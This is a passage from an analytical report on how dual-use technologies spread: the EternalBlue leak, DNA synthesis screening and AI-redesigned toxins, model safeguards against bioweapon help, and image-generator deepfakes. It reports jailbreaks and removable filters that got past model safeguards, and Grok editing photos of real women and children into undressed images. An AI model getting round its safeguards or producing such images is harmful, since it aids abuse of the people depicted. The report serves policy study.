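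Montgomery expects digital technologies to face the same obstacles as centrifuges and to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. His best example is 3-D printing. Anyone can copy the file that describes a part, but printing the part well takes expensive machinery, controlled powders and a lot of practice. The argument holds wherever a file contains instructions for making something physical. It should partly hold for a DNA sequence, which is harmless until a company or laboratory makes the molecule.

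The comparison with centrifuges fails for files that can perform a task as soon as they are run. Zimmermann's encryption program ran on any computer that received it, and the weights of an AI model contain the skill that training produced. The recipient needs enough computing power and some competence in running software, but does not have to repeat the years of practice. Khan's drawings described a discarded machine and led to six years of work, while a stolen copy of a model's weights performs as well as the original on the day it arrives.

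Motives also restrain a small number of governments more reliably than a large number of individuals. There are fewer than 200 states, so if one in a hundred misused a technology, diplomats would have about two cases to deal with. If 100,000 people download a model and one in a hundred misuses it, there are 1,000 people misusing it, most of whom have no alliance or trade agreement to lose. Kemp found that capable states usually hold back, but this is weak evidence about how criminals behave.

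A physical programme can also be undone. Governments have sabotaged centrifuges with the Stuxnet virus and bombed nuclear sites, though Oliver Meier's essay in a European Leadership Network collection (2026) discusses the damage that Israel's attacks on Iran did to non-proliferation. In Libya, the two governments that had tracked the parts could take the machines away. If Libya had bought a file instead, they would have had to rely on its word that no copy remained.

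## EternalBlue, a leaked cyberweapon and two worldwide attacks in 2017

EternalBlue was a program that the NSA used to break into computers running Microsoft Windows. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online, and within eleven weeks attackers had used it in two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, but many users had not installed it.

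### Why the NSA kept the flaw

A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Intelligence agencies value zero-days because they work even against targets who install every update.

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald. The report relies largely on unnamed former employees, one of whom called the intelligence EternalBlue produced "unreal". Early versions crashed so many target computers that staff nicknamed it EternalBlueScreen, and operators needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. One former employee feared that a target might discover the exploit and use it against the Department of Defense,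 whose own computers had the same flaw.

The argument for keeping such flaws is that spying on foreign computers is the NSA's job. Richard Ledgett, the agency's deputy director until 2017, said that disclosing all of them would be "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, who ran the agency from 2005 to 2014, said it reported about 90 percent of the flaws it found. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the other 10 percent probably includes the most useful flaws, and a flaw is often useful because the software is so widely used. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told governments to stop stockpiling flaws they could not protect. Fortune (2017) quotes him comparing the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military, though stolen code, unlike a missile, can be copied.

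### How the United States decides whether to disclose

For years the NSA weighed these questions internally. In spring 2014 President Obama's National Security Council began a review, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, that also involved the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests. An agency that finds a flaw submits it, and the others argue for telling the maker or keeping the flaw secret. Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, told the Post the main difficulty was that a flaw in widely used software gives access to more targets but also exposes more people to harm.

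By 2014 the NSA had probably been using EternalBlue for about two years. When the Shadow Brokers published a first set of the agency's tools in August 2016, officials concluded that the stolen exploits had lost much of their intelligence value and that the NSA should warn the affected companies. According to the Daily Herald report, the agency told Microsoft about EternalBlue after learning that it had been stolen.

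The White House published the review's charter on 15 November 2017, amid concern about leaked tools, The Washington Times (2017) reported. Outsiders still cannot judge how well the process works. ODNI, which oversees American intelligence agencies, reported in its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had first reviewed in earlier years. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 had been patched. It also gave no public figure for flaws the government kept, so nobody outside can check a claim like Alexander's. The journalist Kim Zetter adds in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that some flaws are exempt from review. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the process needs to change now that AI is finding so many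 more flaws.

### How long secret flaws stay secret

Keeping a flaw secret is easier to defend if nobody else is likely to find it. Ablon and Bogart (2017) tried to measure that likelihood in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A group of vulnerability researchers, code-named BUSBY, gave them data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. For each one, Ablon and Bogart checked whether someone else had since made the flaw public.

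An exploit lasted an average of 6.9 years after someone first discovered its flaw. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the stockpile within any one year, but the share ranged from under 1 percent over 90 days to 40 percent over all 14 years. The NSA's five years of undisturbed use were therefore fairly ordinary.

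Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart's data set is small and may be unusual. They also counted flaws that became public, whereas critics of secrecy worry most about a foreign agency that finds the same flaw and tells nobody. Even so, Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, welcomed the study in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, because the debate had often relied on assertion and anecdote.

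EternalBlue, though, became public because someone took it from the NSA, not because someone rediscovered the flaw. Harold Martin, a former contractor, had allegedly taken home almost the agency's whole library of hacking tools over several years, although officials did not know whether the Shadow Brokers got theirs from him. The RAND data cover only rediscovery, so a government estimating the risk of keeping a flaw secret also has to include the chance of theft.

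Ablon and Bogart also measured how long it took to write a working exploit once a researcher had found a usable flaw. The median was 22 days. Nearly a third took a week or less, 71 percent took a month or less, and one took 955 days. These figures predate AI systems that could find flaws and write exploits, so they describe how fast skilled people worked.

### From the patch to the attacks

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
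|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 17 March | First alert to the English health service | 3 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 28 April | Second alert to the health service | 45 |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 |

Microsoft released the patch as one of its regular security updates and warned in *MS17-010* (2017) that attackers could use the worst of the flaws to run their own programs on someone else's computer. Two days later, the American government's computer emergency team published CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), a short notice that encouraged people to install the patch but did not mention the NSA or a theft. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the Post that disclosure to Microsoft had worked but that no senior official then told the public how serious the flaw was.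 Saying more might have tipped off attackers, and it would have meant admitting that the NSA had lost its tools, although the Shadow Brokers had already advertised that loss.

The Shadow Brokers leaked the tools on Good Friday. The first headlines warned of a "Microsoft apocalypse", but late that night Microsoft said it had already patched the flaws, according to an update to *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks* (Roberts, 2017). A skilled attacker who started studying the patch in March and worked at RAND's median pace would have finished an exploit about nine days before the leak. After the leak, even a novice could run the published tools.

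WannaCry appeared 28 days later. It was ransomware, which encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. The criminals had combined EternalBlue with code that made the program spread by itself between machines, which the NSA had never intended. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries (at least 150 by Fortune's count). That evening a security researcher found and activated a "kill switch" in the program, which stopped it from locking more machines.

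NotPetya struck 46 days after WannaCry, when the danger had been front-page news for weeks. The security company Flashpoint (2017) recalled how destructive both attacks were and how fast they spread through a Windows flaw. But NotPetya also collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network.

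Estimates of the damage are rough, since most of the cost was lost business. The risk-modelling company Cyence put WannaCry's worldwide cost at up to $4 billion. A White House assessment put NotPetya's at more than $10 billion, which Tom Bossert, then homeland-security adviser, later confirmed to Wired. Britain's health department estimated in 2018 that WannaCry had cost the National Health Service (NHS) £92 million, mostly for repairing computer systems afterwards.

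### Why hospitals had not installed the patch

The English health service is the best-documented victim, because the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, investigated it. Its *Investigation* (2017) found that WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of some of their devices. The other 46 were not infected, but their work was disrupted, in many cases because staff shut down email and other systems as a precaution when no central advice came. Another 603 organisations were infected, including 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

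Officials counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, including at least 139 urgent referrals for suspected cancer, and estimated that about 19,494 were cancelled in all. No trust reported harm to a patient.

Old software, the popular explanation for the damage, accounts for only a small part of it. About 5 percent of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped updating. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. Health officials had sent two alerts about the patch, the first 56 days before the attack. Those alerts competed for attention with others, since NHS Digital, the service's central IT body, issued 39 between March and May 2017, about three a week.

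Some machines were hard to update. Scanners often had Windows XP built in, and only the manufacturer could change it. Officials said the manufacturers' support was often poor. A hospital could disconnect a scanner from the network, but staff then had to move the images by hand. Some programs would not run on anything newer than XP. Even an ordinary patch can stop a program that depends on the old version. A manager who delays a patch to protect a working blood-testing system can see that risk much more clearly than the risk of an attack. Size added to the difficulty. Two-thirds of the infected trusts employed more staff than the median trust, and some told the auditors that mergers had left them with many different versions of Windows.

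Microsoft issued a patch for XP immediately after the attack, so it was evidently able to make one. XP had lacked a patch until then because Microsoft had decided to end support, which it had announced years in advance. In 2014 the government had told trusts to plan their move away from XP by April 2015.

The health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had acted on alerts, and it held little information about their equipment, so the National Crime Agency had to collect details of affected devices site by site. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and failed all of them, but it had no power to make them improve. It also found that trusts tended to overestimate their readiness. The health service created a checking system on the day of the attack. By Sunday evening, two days later, 44 percent of family doctors' practices had applied the necessary patches.

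Amyas Morse, who headed the audit office, said that basic IT security could have prevented the attack, according to *NHS cyber attack*, a page from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator. His office's evidence mostly supports him. Trusts could have protected even unpatched machines by managing their internet firewalls, which filter incoming traffic. But the auditors found no clear relationship between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership, though inspectors had not been looking at cybersecurity. This suggests that the problem lay more with the whole service than with a few careless managers.

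Inventories are still a problem elsewhere. In October 2026 Jay Gazlay of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, urged federal agencies to keep full lists of the technology they run, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Gazlay argued that most flaws can safely be ignored, so an organisation has to know which of its machines are exposed to pick out the few that matter. The flaw EternalBlue exploited was one of those few, but the March 2017 notice about it looked much like any other.

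### The five dates

| | EternalBlue |
|---|---|
| First restricted capability | About 2012 or earlier, at the NSA |
| General availability | 14 April 2017 |
| First misuse | 12 May 2017 at the latest |
| Defence in place | Patch available from 14 March 2017; many machines still without it on 27 June |
| Rule in force | None that let NHS Digital compel trusts to patch |

The preparation time was more than five years, but software users could start preparing only when Microsoft released the patch, 31 days before the leak and 59 days before WannaCry. If the defence counts as in place from that release, the exposure window is zero. For a hospital that had not installed the patch, the window opened on the morning of 12 May and closed only when staff had updated or disconnected the last vulnerable machine.

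## Gene synthesis, voluntary screening and AI-designed proteins

A DNA sequence is as easy to copy as a computer program, but someone still has to make the molecule, and many laboratories pay a company to do that. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check what they are making and who wants it, but for most of the past twenty years they have decided for themselves whether to do so. Meanwhile, AI tools have made it easier to design new sequences and to get advice on working with them.

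### How an order works

DNA is built from four kinds of nucleotide, so scientists write a sequence as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. A customer sends the string to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. Laboratories use this DNA to develop vaccines, medical tests and drugs. Officials usually write "nucleic acids", which covers both DNA and its close relative RNA.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* likens screening DNA orders to a security check. The supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer is suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Vaccine researchers also order parts of dangerous viruses, so a match does not prove bad intent, and someone at the company may have to find out who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

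RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* points out that suppliers pay for screening while society as a whole benefits. Even companies that believe in screening therefore have a reason to do less of it. Some laboratories also own benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA on the spot, and DNA made this way never passes through a supplier's checks.

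### The voluntary years

In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, treat this as the demonstration that gene synthesis was a dual-use technology. In 2006 a reporter for the British newspaper the Guardian ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a home address. The fragment was 78 letters long, out of about 185,000 in the virus, and could not have made anyone ill, but the company that sold it had not recognised what it was.

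At that time the American government had guidelines for researchers who worked with altered DNA but none for the companies that made it, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Leading suppliers acted before the government did, forming the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreeing on a common screening protocol for its members. That November the Department of Health and Human Services published a draft of its own guidelines, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). It issued the final version in 2010, which companies could ignore without penalty.

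Voluntary screening codes apply only to companies that join them. More than 700 companies worldwide now sell synthetic DNA or RNA, and *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it. In poorer countries, suppliers often lack identifiable screening because no government has raised the subject, rather than because they object to it. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 percent of the world's providers are in China, so American rules alone would leave customers with other places to buy.

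In 2017, Canadian researchers revealed that they had rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from mail-order DNA, and they published the work in 2018. The project cost about $100,000, according to a WIRED podcast transcribed on Podchaser. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which was eradicated in 1980, so the result suggested that someone could rebuild smallpox too. Customer screening would probably not have stopped the researchers, because they were university scientists with a legitimate purpose.

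### The American rules since 2023

The *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) revised the health department's (HHS) earlier guidance. It set baseline standards for suppliers and best practices for everyone else involved, but it was still voluntary. President Biden's executive order on AI then told the White House science office, OSTP, to act, and OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024. Under the framework, scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy only from suppliers that screened.

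According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the framework had two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to check sequences of 200 nucleotides or more against official lists. From 13 October 2026, they were to check sequences of 50 nucleotides or more, and to look for any that could contribute to disease or poisoning, even if their source was not on a list.

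The first stage of the framework had nominally been in effect for nine days when President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research on 5 May 2025. The order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but OSTP had issued nothing when the deadline expired on 3 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. Suppliers did not know which standard applied. On 2 October 2026, Ram (2026) was still warning them in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* to expect the stricter second stage on 13 October, although the government had not published the guidance it had promised.

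On 3 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter that asked Congress to make screening compulsory. American DNA manufacturers signed it too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers had a reason to want a law, because it would also bind competitors who save money by not screening. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, list industry support among the reasons the policy has gained momentum, but also warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

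The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains its main terms:

- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the standards agency NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
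- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed it because it would make misuse harder, but criticised its vague wording and length threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it covers only new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back old ones but do not have to. NIST has to do much of the work but has no guaranteed funding for it.

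### What binds suppliers now

As of December 2026, American suppliers can still sell DNA without screening it. The new policy applies to recipients of federal money, so suppliers that want their business will have to comply, but those that sell only to customers without federal funding will not. An estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Older laws on exports and listed pathogens cover some genetic material but don't require companies to check every order.

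Congress could close the gap. In the Senate, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have sponsored S. 3741, which would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. A House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Policy Lenses* (2026). Neither bill had passed by early December, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January. NTI is asking the next Congress to merge them into one bill.

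The European Union is no further along. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that includes screening duties for suppliers. Ministers settled their position on one part of the package, a directive, in June 2026 (Euronews, *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive*, 2026). In October an Austrian parliamentary committee was still debating the proposal (OTS, *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats*, 2026). The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Mehta and Hopkins think American requirements may in practice spread screening to other countries, because suppliers there have an economic reason to keep access to the American market.

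### The proteins that screening missed

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as instructions for building a protein, and some proteins are toxins. Software that screens DNA orders has mostly looked for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. AI protein design tools can propose a protein with a different sequence that may still work in much the same way, which helps researchers who want a better drug or enzyme. A Microsoft-led team tested whether screening software would still detect a toxin after such a tool had redesigned it.

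Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open-source AI to generate variants of known dangerous proteins. They ran more than 75,000 variants through four commercial screening systems, and thousands went undetected, according to heise online's *Study*. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

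They then treated the weakness like a software zero-day. Starting in late 2023, they told the screening companies in confidence and worked with them for months on a repair. The companies updated their threat databases and adjusted their software. In a second trial the tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reported. The companies had shipped the fixes by the time *Science* published the study on 2 October 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The team also held back the sensitive data and methods. Researchers who want them have to apply to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation in Geneva, and explain who they are and why they need them.

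So the defence was ready before the public knew about the weakness, as Microsoft's 2017 patch was in principle. This fix was easier to deploy because it went into a small number of screening systems, whereas each hospital had to patch its own computers. But the design tools were open source, so someone else could have discovered the weakness before the researchers did, though there is no sign that anyone did.

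The 97 percent figure covers the variants that seemed most likely to work, not all 75,000, and a computer prediction cannot show whether a protein would be toxic. The other 3 percent of those variants got through. Better screening software also makes no difference at suppliers that do not screen. One expert quoted by Science Media Centre expected it to be harder to predict the dangers of proteins that do not exist yet.

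Screening also needs repeated patching. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may have made many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. Alexanian, who now runs DNA security work at the non-profit Sentinel Bio, helped write the 2025 study and close the earlier gap. The three also think that gene-length screening is no longer enough by itself because there are new ways of assembling DNA.

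### Safeguards inside the models

Gene synthesis screening happens just before a design becomes a molecule, but AI companies have added an earlier check, when someone asks a model for help. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. They include filters that read requests and answers and block help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, as well as stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology. It also called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

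Both companies acted before they had proof, which Collingridge thought was very difficult for governments. Acting early was easier for the companies because they can loosen a filter within days if it turns out to be unnecessary. The developer of an open-weight model can't add a filter to copies people have already downloaded.

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, after both companies had tightened their protections. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 95.5 percent for the newer GPT-5.5.

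CAISI also asked the models sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered them less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and in more detail than the American models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The test measured whether and how fully a model answered, but not whether its answers were correct, so it is evidence more about the models' safeguards than about how dangerous the models are.

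SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found even weaker safeguards in GLM-5.2, which refused none of the group's dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The two results may be compatible. In CAISI's cyber tests, the model refused most requests with a plainly malicious purpose but none of the technical tasks without one. It could behave the same way in biology, where a dangerous step often looks like ordinary research.

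CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use on its hosted service. This is a fair comparison for someone who downloads the weights. That person can also remove the model's refusals, so CAISI treats its figures as a minimum for how easy misuse would be. The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though those companies can still repair their models.

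### How much models help a novice

Filters and refusals matter only if the model's help would have made a difference. Researchers use "uplift" for how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone.

Those who expect a lot of uplift cite the models' knowledge. Wormuth, who heads NTI, says that AI now outperforms many PhD-level virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory skills, which can lower the barrier to misuse. The June open letter, in a passage that Ossoff (2026) quoted to the White House, described a real possibility that the knowledge barriers would "meaningfully erode". In a 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and others, novices who worked on written biology problems at a computer were about four times as accurate with a language model as with the internet alone.

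In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet during weeks of harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. In the model group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. With about four successes in one group and five in the other, the trial could only have detected a large effect. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

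An obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, the same obstacle that Montgomery saw in centrifuge drawings. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found another explanation, which is that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. This makes the trial less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice in the next model, while a novice needs months of practice to use a pipette well. The participants used models from mid-2025, and far stronger ones are now on sale.

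Automation might also reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers. The Hindustan Times reports that in 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. According to the best evidence, models help novices a great deal with written problems, but by mid-2025 they had not clearly helped novices with laboratory work. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of the late-2026 models, so both the companies' precautions and doubt about the more alarming forecasts seem reasonable.

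### The five dates

| | Mail-order DNA | AI-redesigned proteins | AI advice on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| First restricted capability | 2002, when specialists made poliovirus | None; the tools were open source | May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out serious help |
| General availability | By 2006 for short fragments | By late 2023 | June 2026 at the latest, with GLM-5.2 |
| First misuse | No known attack | No known attack | No known attack |
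| Defence in place | Voluntary screening from 2009, incomplete | Software fixes before October 2025, incomplete | Filters on closed models from May 2025; none that must survive a download |
| Rule in force | US funding rule from November 2026, in full from October 2027 | The same rule, under which NIST will test screening software | General AI laws, where they apply |

The exposure window, if counted from the first known misuse, is zero in all three columns because there has been no known attack. The preparation time in the last column was at most about thirteen months, from Claude Opus 4 to GLM-5.2, assuming that overall capability is a fair guide to biological capability. The American screening rule will take full effect about sixteen months after GLM-5.2 was released for anyone to download.

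## Image generators and the laws on sexual deepfakes, 2022 to 2026

People were misusing the first widely used open image generator before its developer officially released it. Much of that misuse has been sexual. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording that software has made or altered, often to show a real person doing something they never did. The United States and the European Union now have laws in force against sexual deepfakes, so the full time from a model's release to a legal duty can be measured.

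### A filter that users could switch off

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, announced in April 2022, ran only on the company's own computers, where filters blocked pictures of public figures and other unwanted content. That August, the startup Stability AI gave a rival model, Stable Diffusion, to just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters and that the plan to release it publicly was already controversial. Stability AI released it to the public on 22 August. Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) explained that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that Stability AI had "released the whole thing", so anyone with a good enough graphics card could run it at home.

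Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a filter, a second program that checked each picture and removed unwanted ones. The company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* said that users could readily adjust the filter's settings, and the licence made them responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The filter ran on the user's own computer, so a user could turn it off and still use the model. According to the AI news site ActuIA, the model leaked before its public release, and users of the forum 4chan made nude images with it.

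Stability AI argues in *Stable Safety* that open release helps safety because researchers and authorities can "look under the hood" of a model to evaluate it. That is an advantage, but any fault they find can be fixed only in future versions.

### Versions trained for abuse

With the filter switched off, a user can generate whatever the original model can draw. To get more, people fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on their own pictures. Low-rank adaptation needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file that alters the output. According to *Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), an ordinary home computer can do this training, and the files are easy to share and work offline. The IWF is a British charity with legal permission to search for child sexual abuse imagery and have it removed.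 In December 2025 its analysts found 202 such models on a single forum on the dark web, the part of the internet that needs a special browser. Some reproduced the likenesses of known victims.

The first altered versions of Stable Diffusion are hard to date. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) began monitoring AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery in early 2023. By June, ten months after Stable Diffusion's release, it had found seven addresses on the open web that appeared to contain such imagery, according to BOOM's *AI-generated child sexual abuse material nightmare is now a reality*.

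Later in 2023 the charity studied one month of posts on a dark-web forum devoted to such material. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images, of which analysts selected 11,108 as potentially criminal. Twelve analysts spent 87.5 hours assessing these, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*, or about 28 seconds an image. They judged 2,978 to be illegal under British law, including 2,562 so realistic that the law would treat them like photographs of real abuse, according to IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true*. The study showed that people were making the material in large quantities, but it covered only one forum and didn't measure how much existed elsewhere.

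Offenders have preferred to make such images with open models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found that members of some dark-web forums warn each other against online services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and ban people who try to use them, because a company could trace their activity. Monitoring by closed services therefore seems to deter these offenders, but they use downloaded models instead.

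### What the counts measure

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) acted on 42 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery in 2023, not counting nine that fell under a separate law on non-photographic images, according to its *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. Reports containing realistic AI material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

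One report can contain many images, so the charity also counts individual items. It found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, a 14 percent rise according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586.

People were probably not making fewer still images with AI. Analysts label an image as AI-generated only when its source or metadata shows it, and the best ones now look like ordinary photographs. Analysts also cannot see what people keep on their own computers or send through encrypted channels. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts the AI share at 1 percent of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025. The true share is likely higher, though nobody can say by how much.

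Surveys of children suggest that the problem extends far beyond the criminal forums. In a study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL across 11 countries, at least 1.2 million children reported that someone had turned their pictures into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. British children can report sexual images of themselves through the Report Remove service. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

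Many people who make sexual deepfakes lack technical skill and use "nudify" sites and apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In 2024 South Korean police faced thousands of sexual deepfakes that had spread through Telegram groups covering more than 200 schools, universities and military units. More than 80 percent of the people they arrested were teenagers. Nudify services also need advertising, and Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 advertisements for them on Meta's platforms in 2025.

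### The Take It Down Act

American states moved at different speeds, and by early 2026, 45 had made AI-generated or computer-edited child abuse imagery a crime. Federal prosecutors could already charge people who made such images of a real child, or use obscenity law when the child was wholly invented. Adults had less protection, and Congress responded with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025.

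The act immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now In Full Effect* gives the maximum sentences as two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. Websites and apps that host users' posts got another year to prepare, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule with fines of up to $53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

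Stable Diffusion had been public for about 33 months when the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, and for about 45 months when platforms' duties under the act began. Congress wrote that 12-month delay into the act.

The act covers publishing an image or threatening to publish it, so someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it does not break this law. The fake must also be indistinguishable from a real picture to a reasonable viewer, and it must show certain kinds of nudity or sexual content. An ordinary swimsuit photo probably would not meet that last requirement, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026). This limit became important seven months after the act was signed.

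### Grok's picture editing

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI added picture editing to its chatbot Grok, according to *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026). Users of Musk's social network X, where Grok has its own account, asked it to alter photographs of real people. Many of the results showed women and children undressed or in bikinis, and they appeared publicly on X.

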